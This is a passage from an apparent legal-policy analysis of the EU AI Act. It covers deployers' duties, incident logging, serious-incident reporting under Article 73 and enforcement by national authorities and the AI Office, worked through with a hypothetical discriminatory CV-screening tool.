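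Some deployers will not know that they have duties of their own. A practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes, in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a recurring belief that these matters are "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience, but the mistake is easy to make because the provider has more duties.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A 2026 amendment weakened the more general duty on AI literacy in Article 4. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amended text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The EU's data protection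 board and supervisor had recommended keeping a duty on companies to ensure literacy (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

Even a competent employer has reasons not to report a risk. Rejected applicants bear most of the harm, while an employer that reports must stop using the tool and read the CVs by hand. The provider can reduce this burden by keeping an earlier version ready for use or by refunding fees during a suspension. It can also program the tool to raise an alert when its results change, so that detection does not depend on a recruiter choosing to look for problems.

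### Police data

Article 26(5) repeats Article 72's exclusion of sensitive operational police data. Article 3(38) defines this as operational data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, where disclosing the data could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings. A suspect's photograph might well qualify, but the number of false matches in a year usually would not, so a police force could often give the provider error rates without identifying a case. The exclusion does not release the police from the duty to suspend a system that may present a risk.

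In practice, the police force is the first to decide what is sensitive, and it may prefer to disclose too little. For software that identifies people from recorded footage, Article 26(10) partly compensates by requiring the police to document each use in the case file and send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. These reports also exclude sensitive operational data, and they do not go to the provider. A purchase contract could give the provider some of the missing information by requiring the force to run the provider's test images regularly and return the error rates.

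### Personal data and trade secrets

A recruitment tool's logs contain personal data, and Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law in force. An employer therefore needs a legal basis for sending applicants' records to the provider, and should send no more than the purpose requires. The European Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how data protection law and the Act interact. The IAPP (2026) reported in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

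The rules are tighter for special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex. Article 4a allows providers and deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. An employer that relies on Article 4a to check its shortlists for ethnic bias therefore cannot send the provider a file listing applicants and their ethnic origin.

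An employer can calculate the rates itself and send totals. To work out the pooled shortlisting rate, the provider needs only the number of applicants and the number shortlisted in each group from each employer. If the fifty employers together report 800 shortlisted out of 5,000 women, the provider can calculate the 16% and its standard error without seeing any CVs. Very small groups need care, because a total of one may identify a person. The method also works better for detecting a fault than for explaining it, since totals do not show which line of which CV the software misread.

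Trade secrets can also keep a provider from learning enough about a general-purpose model that another company supplies. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. It also allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary template terms for these contracts. According to Punzi and colleagues, the templates have not yet appeared, and large model suppliers have much more bargaining power than the firms that build on their models. Smaller providers can borrow from existing sample contracts, including public procurement clauses that the Commission helped to develop.

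### Software the provider cannot see

A provider that hosts its system can usually observe each use, within the limits of data protection law. One that offers its system for download may receive no information about its use and may not know who uses it. Publishing a high-risk system under an open-source licence does not remove the provider's duties, so the provider must still monitor the system even if it has few ways to do so.

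To remedy this, the provider can require registration before download, add a function that exports totals from the logs, and publish an address for fault reports. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, which may help the provider find some of its users. The provider will still not know about a private employer that downloads a free tool and never contacts it. In those cases, the provider depends on other sources, such as its own repeated tests.

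Systems made of several parts have a related problem, because each part may keep a different log. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when several AI agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures the whole decision. The paper proposes a common protocol for tracing events between agents but leaves its formal specification to future work. Until such a protocol exists, a provider can at least give each application one reference number and require every component to record it.

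The provider also needs to know which version of each component was running. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that the Act points towards a need for model version attestation (proof of which version was in use) but does not define it. A provider that calls an outside model over the internet may have only the supplier's label as evidence of the version.

### One log record, from employer to correction

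Suppose that in March 2028 an employer runs version 3.2 of the CV tool on its own computers. The provider designed the log with the questions on Article 12 from Punzi and colleagues' checklist in mind. These ask, among other things, about timestamps, model versions, input and calls to outside models. One rejected application produces this record:

| Entry | Content | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
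| Time | 14 March 2028, 09:42 | Places the result before or after an update |
| Application | No. 4417, payroll clerk | Links the record to the CV and the vacancy |
| Version and settings | Tool 3.2, installed 1 March; standard settings; outside model's version label | Identifies other employers with the same configuration |
| Extraction | Three previous jobs found | Allows a comparison with the CV |
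| Score | 58, with a cut-off of 65 | Explains the rejection |
| Recruiter's action | None | Shows that nobody overrode the result |

Nothing in the record looks wrong. On 28 March a recruiter doing the monthly check opens the CV and counts six jobs, three of them part-time. The tool has missed all the part-time work. The recruiter finds the same error in other rejected applications, most of them from women.

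The employer now has reason to consider that the tool may present a risk to fundamental rights. The employer suspends its use of the tool, informs the provider and the market surveillance authority, and logs the time of the suspension. It also sends the provider the relevant log entries, without names or CVs.

The provider runs its fixed set of test CVs through both versions. Version 3.1 finds the part-time jobs, but version 3.2 does not. The provider then asks other employers for the average number of jobs the tool extracted per application. Since 1 March, the average has dropped where employers installed version 3.2 and stayed level where they kept 3.1. A change in the applicants is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and the test results suggest that the update caused it.

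Article 20 now applies. The provider withdraws version 3.2, restores 3.1 and informs its distributors, the employers and the authority. It must also investigate the causes together with the employer that reported the fault.

Restoring the old version does not help the applicants whom the tool has already rejected. Article 20 requires the provider to correct the system but not to reconsider past decisions, so the employers would have to rescore those applications on their own initiative or under other law. They can do this in late March because the logs still exist. If the recruiter had found the error in October, the employer could lawfully have deleted the record of application 4417 and might no longer have been able to tell which applicants had missed an interview because of the fault.

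## Reporting serious incidents

Some women missed out on an interview because the CV tool overlooked part-time jobs. Whether its provider must also file a formal report depends on whether this counts as a "serious incident". Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any such incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. Reports on some systems built on a company's own general-purpose model go to the AI Office instead, under a rule that the European Parliament and Council added in 2026.

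Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The Act does not define "incident", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025, not yet final) gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples. A system also malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. These events are reportable only if they lead to one of the four harms.

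### The four kinds of harm

The first kind of serious incident is a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission's list of health harms, borrowed from guidance on medical devices, includes life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, and even temporary impairment of a body function. A psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from significant daily activities. This threshold is fairly low, and one injured person is enough to meet it.

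The second kind, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, has a much higher threshold. In the Commission's view, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or wipes out records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. Damage to a rail junction would also qualify if engineers could not repair or replace the junction for years. If an AI system blacked out a region for two days and engineers then restored the supply with all equipment intact, the disruption would be reversible and would not fall into this category, even if it affected millions of people.

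The third is the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. The legislators left out the word "serious" here, though they used it for the other three. The Commission would nevertheless require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly, and on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

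Some limit makes practical sense. Data protection law also protects a fundamental right, so on a literal reading a provider might have to report a system that kept one applicant's CV a week too long. The Commission fears that authorities would receive many reports that need no action. But the definition contains no requirement of scale. The OECD, whose definitions the Commission says it wants to follow where possible, distinguishes an AI incident, which can involve any violation of human rights, from a serious AI incident, which must involve a serious violation. Even the stricter definition does not require many victims. Requiring seriousness but not scale would exclude the late deletion of a CV and still cover the wrongful arrest of one man after a false face match. It would also treat violations of rights more like harm to health, for which one victim is enough.

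The fourth kind is serious harm to property or the environment. For property, the Commission asks mainly whether the damage makes the object unusable for its purpose, and also considers cultural value, permanence and effects on people's livelihoods. In any case, the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is €3,000 for a lift that cost €60,000. For the environment, the Commission points to existing EU directives and to the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

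### When the system counts as the cause

The Commission proposes a test familiar from liability law, under which an incident caused a harm if the harm in its concrete form would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. The cause may be indirect, which matters because most high-risk systems inform decisions that people then make. If software misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient comes to harm, the software's error is a cause. The same is true if a recruitment tool discards qualified candidates because of their ethnicity and the employer considers only the remaining candidates.

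The Commission excludes harm due to wrong and unexpected use, or to unexpected errors by users. A provider should not have to answer for a hospital that uses a scheduling program to choose drug doses. But the provider is the first to judge what was unexpected, and it has an interest in blaming the user. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines incidents more carefully, including user errors that stem from a device's ergonomic features. If nurses at five hospitals all misread the same screen, the screen's design is probably at fault. The first error may look like one nurse's mistake, but if the provider doesn't report it, authorities can't connect it with the other four.

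### The deadlines and what starts them

| Type of incident | The provider must report immediately once it | And at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | establishes a causal link with the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident |
| Death of a person | establishes or suspects a causal relationship | 10 days after becoming aware |
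| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | becomes aware of it | 2 days after becoming aware |

The deadlines are outer limits. A provider that confirms on the third day that its tool injured someone must report then, not wait until the fifteenth. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its tool was the cause.

Lawyers may well argue about when a provider becomes "aware". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established a causal link or its reasonable likelihood. On that reading, a provider that spent a month investigating before it accepted a link could still report on time. The definition partly supports this reading, since an event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm. However, the AI Act mentions the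 link only in the duty to report immediately, and it sets the 15-day limit with the words "in any event". If both periods began with the causal link, the longer one would serve almost no purpose. The better reading is that the 15 days begin when the provider knows of the harm and of its system's possible part in it.

The reporting period also starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This may refer only to deployers that have taken over the reporting duty because they cannot reach the provider. If it applies more widely, a deployer's delay leaves the provider less time to report. The European Commission would give deployers 24 hours to inform the provider, and would let them treat the provider as unreachable if it does not reply within another 24 hours. An employer that discovers a widespread infringement at noon on Monday could therefore write to the provider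 at noon on Tuesday and wait until noon on Wednesday for a reply. It would have kept to both limits, but the two-day reporting period would have ended before anyone had written to an authority.

A provider that does not yet know enough may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The Commission's draft says the provider "should" do so if necessary to meet the deadline, specifically if it cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible. Article 73 sets no date for the complete report, so an authority that wants it by a certain day will have to ask.

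### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, which in the Commission's view includes answering them within 24 hours. It must inform them before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

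The European Commission interprets "alter" broadly, to include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. Restoring an earlier version of the CV tool could therefore be an alteration, even though Article 20 requires the provider to correct the fault immediately. The provider can meet both duties because it only has to inform the authorities first, not wait for their permission. It can send a message, save a complete copy of the faulty version with its settings and logs, and restore the old version the same afternoon. Software is easier to preserve than a crashed lift, but a system that learns continuously may overwrite the state that caused the harm before anyone notices, unless the provider saves copies at regular intervals.

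The authority has seven days from receiving the notification to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation. That may be enough time to order a halt to sales, but it will seldom be enough to find out why a model failed, particularly if the first report was incomplete. The authority must also pass the notification on to the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted, and inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report or tell the people harmed.

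### A recruitment tool in one country, then in three

Suppose a company in Austria first sells a version of the CV tool in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. Employers in Belgium, France and Italy use it. In September a Belgian employer relies on Article 4a to check for ethnic bias and finds that the tool has rejected all 40 applicants from one minority, although it shortlists 20% of applicants overall. If the tool shortlisted these applicants at the same rate as the rest, the probability of this result would be 0.8^40, about 1 in 7,500.

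| Date in 2028 | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | The Belgian employer discovers the pattern | It suspends use and, on the Commission's reading, has 24 hours to inform the provider |
| 5 September | The provider receives the totals | The 15-day limit runs until 20 September, or 19 September if the employer's awareness counts |
| 6 September | The provider tests pairs of CVs that differ only in the name; names typical of the minority score 30 points lower | A causal link is now likely, so the provider reports to the Belgian authority immediately |
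| 12 September | Employers in France and Italy confirm the same pattern | The infringement now clearly affects three countries, and each country's authority must receive a report |
| 13 September | Seven days have passed since the first report | The Belgian authority must have taken appropriate measures |

The employer may send only totals, but the provider can establish the link by testing the system with invented CVs. A provider would be unwise not to report the case because it involves only forty applicants at one employer. That is hardly a "large scale" in the ordinary sense, but ethnic exclusion in recruitment is one of the Commission's examples.

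It is difficult to tell when the two-day limit for widespread infringements applies. Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting the interests of individuals and meets a geographical condition. Either it harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it took place or the company responsible is based, or the same operator engages in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. The Act has no "or" between these two conditions, but they make most sense as alternatives. The Commission adds that the infringement must itself be a serious incident. It describes collective interests as interests that a group of people shares and EU law protects, which should include a minority's interest in equal treatment.

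The facts known on 12 September meet either condition. But the definition also covers acts that are *likely* to harm people. On 6 September the provider learned that the fault lay in the software, and it knew that employers in France and Italy were running the same version, so harm there was likely before anyone had confirmed it. On this reading the two-day deadline was 8 September, and a provider that waited for the French and Italian figures on 12 September missed it by four days. As soon as a test shows that the fault is in the version itself, the safe course is to report in every country where employers use it.

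The outcome would be different if the fault lay in the employers' settings. If the Belgian employer had configured the tool to reject graduates of certain foreign schools, there would be no reason to suspect harm in France or Italy. If employers in all three countries had independently chosen such a setting, each would be a separate operator committing its own infringement, and the single-operator condition would not be met.

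### Exceptions for incidents that other laws cover

For medical devices and their AI safety components, Article 73(10) limits reporting to infringements of fundamental rights. A fatal misdiagnosis by diagnostic software therefore falls under medical device law. If the same software misses tumours more often in patients with dark skin, its provider may have to report that under the AI Act, to an authority chosen by the member state.

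Article 73(9) makes a similar exception for Annex III systems whose providers are subject to EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. The European Commission names three such laws. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators of essential services to report significant disruptions within 24 hours. The NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has standard forms for financial firms to report major computer incidents.

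The Commission concludes that for AI in critical infrastructure, only rights infringements remain reportable under the AI Act. It gives the example of a system that decides where to cut power in a shortage and systematically cuts off poor districts because it uses a proxy for household income. The AI Act would not require a report if the same system burned out an irreplaceable transformer.

This conclusion goes further than Article 73(9), which exempts *providers* that are subject to equivalent laws. The infrastructure directives apply mainly to companies that run grids, pipelines or railways, and these companies are often deployers. A software firm that sells a control program to a grid operator may have no reporting duty under either directive. If the exception still covers its program, the operator reports the damaged transformer to one authority, perhaps without knowing that the software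 caused the damage, and the firm that could find the cause reports nothing.

Under the broad reading, the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure disruptions would also rarely apply, since the AI systems most likely to cause them would be exempt. This reading fits poorly with an earlier passage of the same draft, where the Commission writes that an infrastructure incident reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. The Commission will have to choose between the readings in its final guidance. Limiting the exception to providers that have an equivalent duty would follow the Act's text and close the reporting gap.

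Products such as lifts and toys have no exception, so their providers may have to report the same accident under both the AI Act and product law. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars and aircraft, because those products have their own regimes. The Commission's draft still groups machinery with lifts and toys, but the Omnibus has made that grouping out of date.

Reporting duties can also overlap after a cyberattack. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Suppose an attacker breaks into the CV tool, copies applicants' data and changes the scoring so that it excludes a minority. The provider could have to report the security incident under the Cyber Resilience Act, report the data breach, and file a report under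 Article 73, each with its own deadline and recipient. The Commission has promised to explain how these rules interact.

Because the exceptions exclude most medical, transport and infrastructure accidents, many of the remaining reports will probably concern discrimination and other infringements of rights. The Commission's narrow reading of that category is therefore important, even though it appears in only one paragraph of a long draft.

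### A draft without a final version

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The delay does limited harm while the high-risk rules have no practical effect, but companies need time to build reporting procedures before December 2027.

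The draft is unfinished. The Commission left blank the criteria for when a provider should contact the outside body that assessed its system, and an example of a reportable incident involving a medical device. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the form has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. A common form should help authorities compare reports from different providers, as long as the providers agree on what to report.

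That agreement is doubtful. While the consultation was open, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or vague, and that industry had broadly criticized them because companies could not build reliable reporting procedures on them. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an article written before the draft, questions how anyone can assess the threshold of seriousness uniformly when the entire reporting process depends on it. The draft addresses part of this criticism by giving usable examples of "irreversible" and putting a figure on property damage. For rights, the Commission has mostly replaced one vague term with two others, since it does not explain how many people make a "large scale" or how deep an interference must be to count as "significant".

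A company may also hesitate to report discrimination because doing so comes close to admitting wrongdoing. The provider must decide that someone has infringed EU law, often before any court or equality body has considered the case. A difference in shortlisting rates can be lawful if the employer has an objective justification for the criterion behind it, and a provider's lawyers will be tempted to assume that there is one. The final guidance could reduce this reluctance by stating that a provider need only report a *likely* infringement and that reporting it is not an admission of liability.

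### Harm that no report will mention

Article 73 does not cover near misses, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that actually leads to harm. If a diagnostic program overlooks a tumour and a radiologist notices it in time, the patient is not harmed and there is no serious incident. The OECD would call this an AI hazard. OlarteMoure describes the duty as covering systems that cause "or may cause" harm, which is broader than the Act's definition. Other EU laws are less restrictive: NIS2 covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers those that could significantly disrupt essential services.

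An authority may still hear of some near misses because providers and deployers have separate duties to warn it about risky systems. But both duties require someone to conclude that the system is dangerous, which is hard to do from one error that a colleague caught. Neither duty has a fixed deadline or a common form. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models covered one prominent incident but might miss future ones.

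Small losses to many people are also likely to go unreported. If a faulty credit-scoring program adds €20 a year to the interest that 500,000 borrowers pay, together they lose €10 million a year. The error makes nobody ill and damages no object, so it fits none of the four categories unless it falls on a protected group or breaks some other law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission says assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale and monetary value of the harm, which might allow small losses to add up. But its criteria for property concern damaged objects, and the health category refers to serious harm to *a person*, so a thousand mild injuries would not obviously qualify.

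The two faults in the CV tool show how uneven the results can be. About eight people lost an interview because of the ethnic exclusion in Belgium, since 20% of the 40 applicants would normally have been shortlisted. This fault resembles one of the Commission's examples, and a careful provider would report it within days. The earlier fault lowered women's shortlisting rate from 20% to 16%, so 200 of 5,000 women applicants lost an interview each month. It affected more people and may well be unlawful indirect discrimination. But it excluded nobody because of her sex, each employer lost only about four women from its shortlist, and a provider could argue that the interference was not "significant".

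The causation test makes that argument easier to make. Suppose the fault removed some women from the shortlist and added none. Out of every 100 female applicants, 84 were then rejected, and four of those would have been shortlisted without the fault. The chance that a given rejected woman lost her interview because of the fault is 4 in 84, or less than 5%. Each rejection, considered alone, was therefore probably not due to the fault, even though 200 of them every month certainly were. The final guidance should allow providers and authorities to apply the test to a group as well as to a person.

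In many cases, nobody will suspect the software. If an ambulance service's AI system ranks an emergency call too low and the patient dies, the family may never learn that software ranked the call. The service may see only that the patient was very ill, and the provider has little reason to notice one low score among thousands. Neither becomes aware of a serious incident, so the reporting deadlines in Article 73 never start.

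## The authorities and their powers

A market surveillance authority can act on a provider's incident report, a complaint, a deployer's warning or its own suspicions. It can order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. Which authority is responsible depends on what the system does, who built it and who uses it.

### Who supervises what

Article 70 requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments. Article 74, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, assigns several kinds of system to particular supervisors, and Article 75 assigns others to the AI Office.

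| System | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts | The authority that already inspects those products |
| Systems that banks and insurers supply or use in direct connection with financial services | The national financial supervisor |
| Policing, migration, border control, courts and elections | The data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions |
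| Systems that EU institutions supply or use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Most systems built on the same company's general-purpose model, and those in very large online platforms | The AI Office |
| Other Annex III systems, including most recruitment tools | Whichever authority the member state chooses |

A member state may choose a different authority for the first two rows if it ensures coordination with the usual one.

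Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies, ombudsmen and other bodies that protect fundamental rights access to evidence about Annex III systems, but the Act does not let them order a provider to change its system. Under the 2024 wording, they could request documentation themselves and had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, they must go through that authority, which obtains the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents do not show whether someone has infringed a right, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The European Parliament and Council stress that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. The new route spares companies duplicate requests, but the bodies now depend on an authority that may be short of staff.

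Two other bodies give advice. The European AI Board has one representative from each member state and tries to keep national practice consistent, but it cannot overrule an authority. The Commission selects independent experts for the scientific panel, which mainly supports the AI Office. National authorities can also consult the panel, though they may have to pay. Article 84 also requires the Commission to designate testing facilities that can advise national authorities. A small country may need this help to examine an unfamiliar system.

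### Opening a case and getting the evidence

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, an undated web page, describes complaints as an essential contribution to effective enforcement. The authority must take them into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and gives the complainant no right to a decision. Article 26(11) requires an employer to tell a rejected job applicant that an Annex III system was involved, and the applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86. One explanation will seldom reveal a pattern, so the most useful complaints will probably come from trade unions, equality groups and employees of the provider. EU whistleblower protection covers employees who report breaches.

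In the Belgian case of September 2028, the CV tool gave lower scores to applicants with names typical of one minority. Suppose the provider changes the tool to ignore names and declares the problem solved. The Belgian authority is not convinced, because the tool still rejects nearly all applicants from that minority.

The authority can start by requesting documents. Article 21 requires the provider to answer a reasoned request with all the information needed to demonstrate conformity, and to hand over the logs it controls. The technical documentation includes the monitoring plan, so the authority can check whether the provider followed its own thresholds. Article 74(12) also gives the authority full access, where necessary, to the provider's training, validation and testing data, through a remote connection if appropriate.

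The authority can also test the tool itself. The EU's market surveillance regulation lets inspectors obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. An inspector could therefore open a customer account and submit 500 pairs of invented CVs without names. The two CVs in each pair are identical, except that one lists membership of a cultural association typical of the minority. Suppose the tool treats both CVs alike in 480 pairs, and in the other 20 shortlists only the CV without the association. If the extra line made no difference, either CV in those 20 pairs would be equally likely to be shortlisted, and the probability of this result would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

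The inspector has shown this without seeing any source code. Article 74(13) allows access to the code only if it is necessary for assessing conformity and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets and restricts the authority less than it may seem, because the effect of the association in a trained system usually lies in numerical parameters learned from data, which the code alone would not reveal. Article 74(13) does not mention those parameters, so a provider might dispute a request for them.

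If the fault comes from another company's general-purpose model, the authority may be unable to get the information it needs. Once it has made all appropriate efforts to get it, the authority can ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, keep it confidential and delete it when they no longer need it. Police forces that provide their own systems may keep the technical documentation on their premises, where only inspectors with security clearance can read it.

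### From a national order to an EU-wide ban

An authority that has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it under Article 79. It checks the system against all the Act's requirements, with particular attention to vulnerable groups, and cooperates with the rights bodies if rights are at risk. Article 79 sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation.

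If the system does not comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so employers who already had the CV tool could keep using it. Recall means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days or the period in the relevant product law, whichever is shorter. A provider can switch off a feature in that time but may struggle to retrain and retest a model, so it will often have to disable the system first and repair it later.

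The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. If the provider fails to act, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2028 | The Belgian authority receives the incident report |
| 2 October | After its tests, it orders a correction within 15 working days |
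| 23 October | The period ends; the provider disputes the finding and changes nothing |
| 24 October | Belgium provisionally bans the tool and notifies the others |
| 24 January 2029 | If nobody has objected, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the tool too |
| 24 April 2029 | If somebody has objected, the Commission must have decided by now |

An objection might come from Austria, where the provider is based. Article 81 then requires the Commission to consult the Belgian authority and the provider, and to decide within six months of the Belgian notification. If it upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the tool. If it rejects the ban, Belgium must lift it. (For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the three-month and six-month periods shrink to 30 and 60 days.)

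The Belgian ban stays in force during the dispute but covers only Belgium. Employers in France and Italy could receive faulty shortlists for more than seven months after the first report unless the authorities there act themselves. Lifts, medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I instead follow the procedure in the relevant product law, if that procedure offers equivalent protection.

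Article 79 does not set out what a provider must prove to get a banned system back on the market. Perez finds that only seven of the forty governance instruments he surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping AI, and that none fully explains how to coordinate a stop. He contrasts this with a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages until 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the weakness that prompted the order. A Belgian authority could attach similar conditions to its order, such as passing the paired-CV test, but it would have to devise them itself.

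Authorities can also act on formal breaches under Article 83, for example if the CE marking is missing or the technical documentation is not available. Because the monitoring plan is part of that documentation, an authority could argue that a provider with no plan falls under this article. The authority could then demand a plan without proving that the system had harmed anyone, and restrict sales if the provider refused. A plan that exists but contains almost nothing would be harder to challenge under Article 83.

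### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people. Suppose two neighbouring ambulance services use different dispatch programs, both compliant. On busy nights, each program sends out its last vehicles on the assumption that the other service has some in reserve. Patients wait too long, although neither program has a defect that its conformity assessment would have revealed.

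After evaluating a system under Article 79 and consulting the relevant rights body, the authority must require the companies to remove the danger within a period it sets. It must also inform the Commission, which examines the measure even if no member state objects. Article 82 gives the Commission no deadline for its decision.

This power partly makes up for providers' freedom to choose their own accuracy benchmarks, since an authority can act on a real danger without proving that a benchmark was too low. The grounds are broad and include "other aspects of public interest protection" as well as health, safety and rights. However, the article applies only to high-risk systems, and a provider commits no infringement, and so cannot be fined, unless it ignores the order.

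### The AI Office becomes the only supervisor

Under the 2024 version of Article 75, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The Omnibus made this power exclusive to the AI Office and extended it to cases where the system and model come from different providers in the same corporate group. It also added AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act.

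National authorities remain responsible for four groups of systems built on a company's own model:

- systems related to products covered by Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, in the last case in direct connection with financial services;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor continues to supervise AI in EU institutions. The four exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms and search engines.

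The third exception covers only systems that the authorities themselves *provide*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes it as covering systems that they *use*, which is much wider. Under the Act's wording, if an AI company builds a system on its own model and sells it to a police force, the AI Office supervises the company and the national authority supervises the police.

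The same division applies to recruitment. National authorities supervise CV-screening tools built on another company's model. If the model's developer sells its own CV-screening tool, the AI Office supervises the developer, but national authorities still supervise the employers that use the tool. A rejected applicant in Belgium may not know whether the software or the employer's settings caused the rejection, and so may not know which supervisor to complain to.

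Serious incident reports on these systems go to the AI Office, which must promptly pass relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. The harm often occurs in a different country. If an American company has its representative in Ireland and its CV tool discriminates in Belgium, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. The Belgian authority should still hear about the incident from the employer, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform their national authorities.

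A national authority that suspects the provider of an infringement can ask the AI Office to investigate. The authority must give reasons and describe the facts. The AI Office must reply without undue delay, and within four months at most, saying whether it will use its powers. Article 75 sets no shorter limit for emergencies.

The AI Act overlaps with platform law in regulating ChatGPT. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. Böswald sees the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as necessary for duties concerning the model itself. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. The Omnibus makes this harder, because the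 European Parliament and Council specify in the recitals that information obtained under one law may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

### Inspections, commitments and decisions

Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office the powers of a national authority over these systems and a procedure of its own. It can send a company a "simple request" for information, which the company may decline to answer, though it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. It can also demand information by formal decision, which the company must answer. The AI Office has already sent simple requests under its separate powers over general-purpose models, the first on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

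If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement, it can open a formal investigation. It can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, require the company to preserve data, and bring in outside experts. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the measure is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can recover the full cost of its work from a company that has broken the rules.

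A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. A model developer whose CV tool has disadvantaged one group might promise to run 500 paired CVs through every new version and send the AI Office the results each month. Such a commitment would be more specific than anything in Article 72. If the company broke its commitments or had supplied misleading facts, the AI Office could reopen the case.

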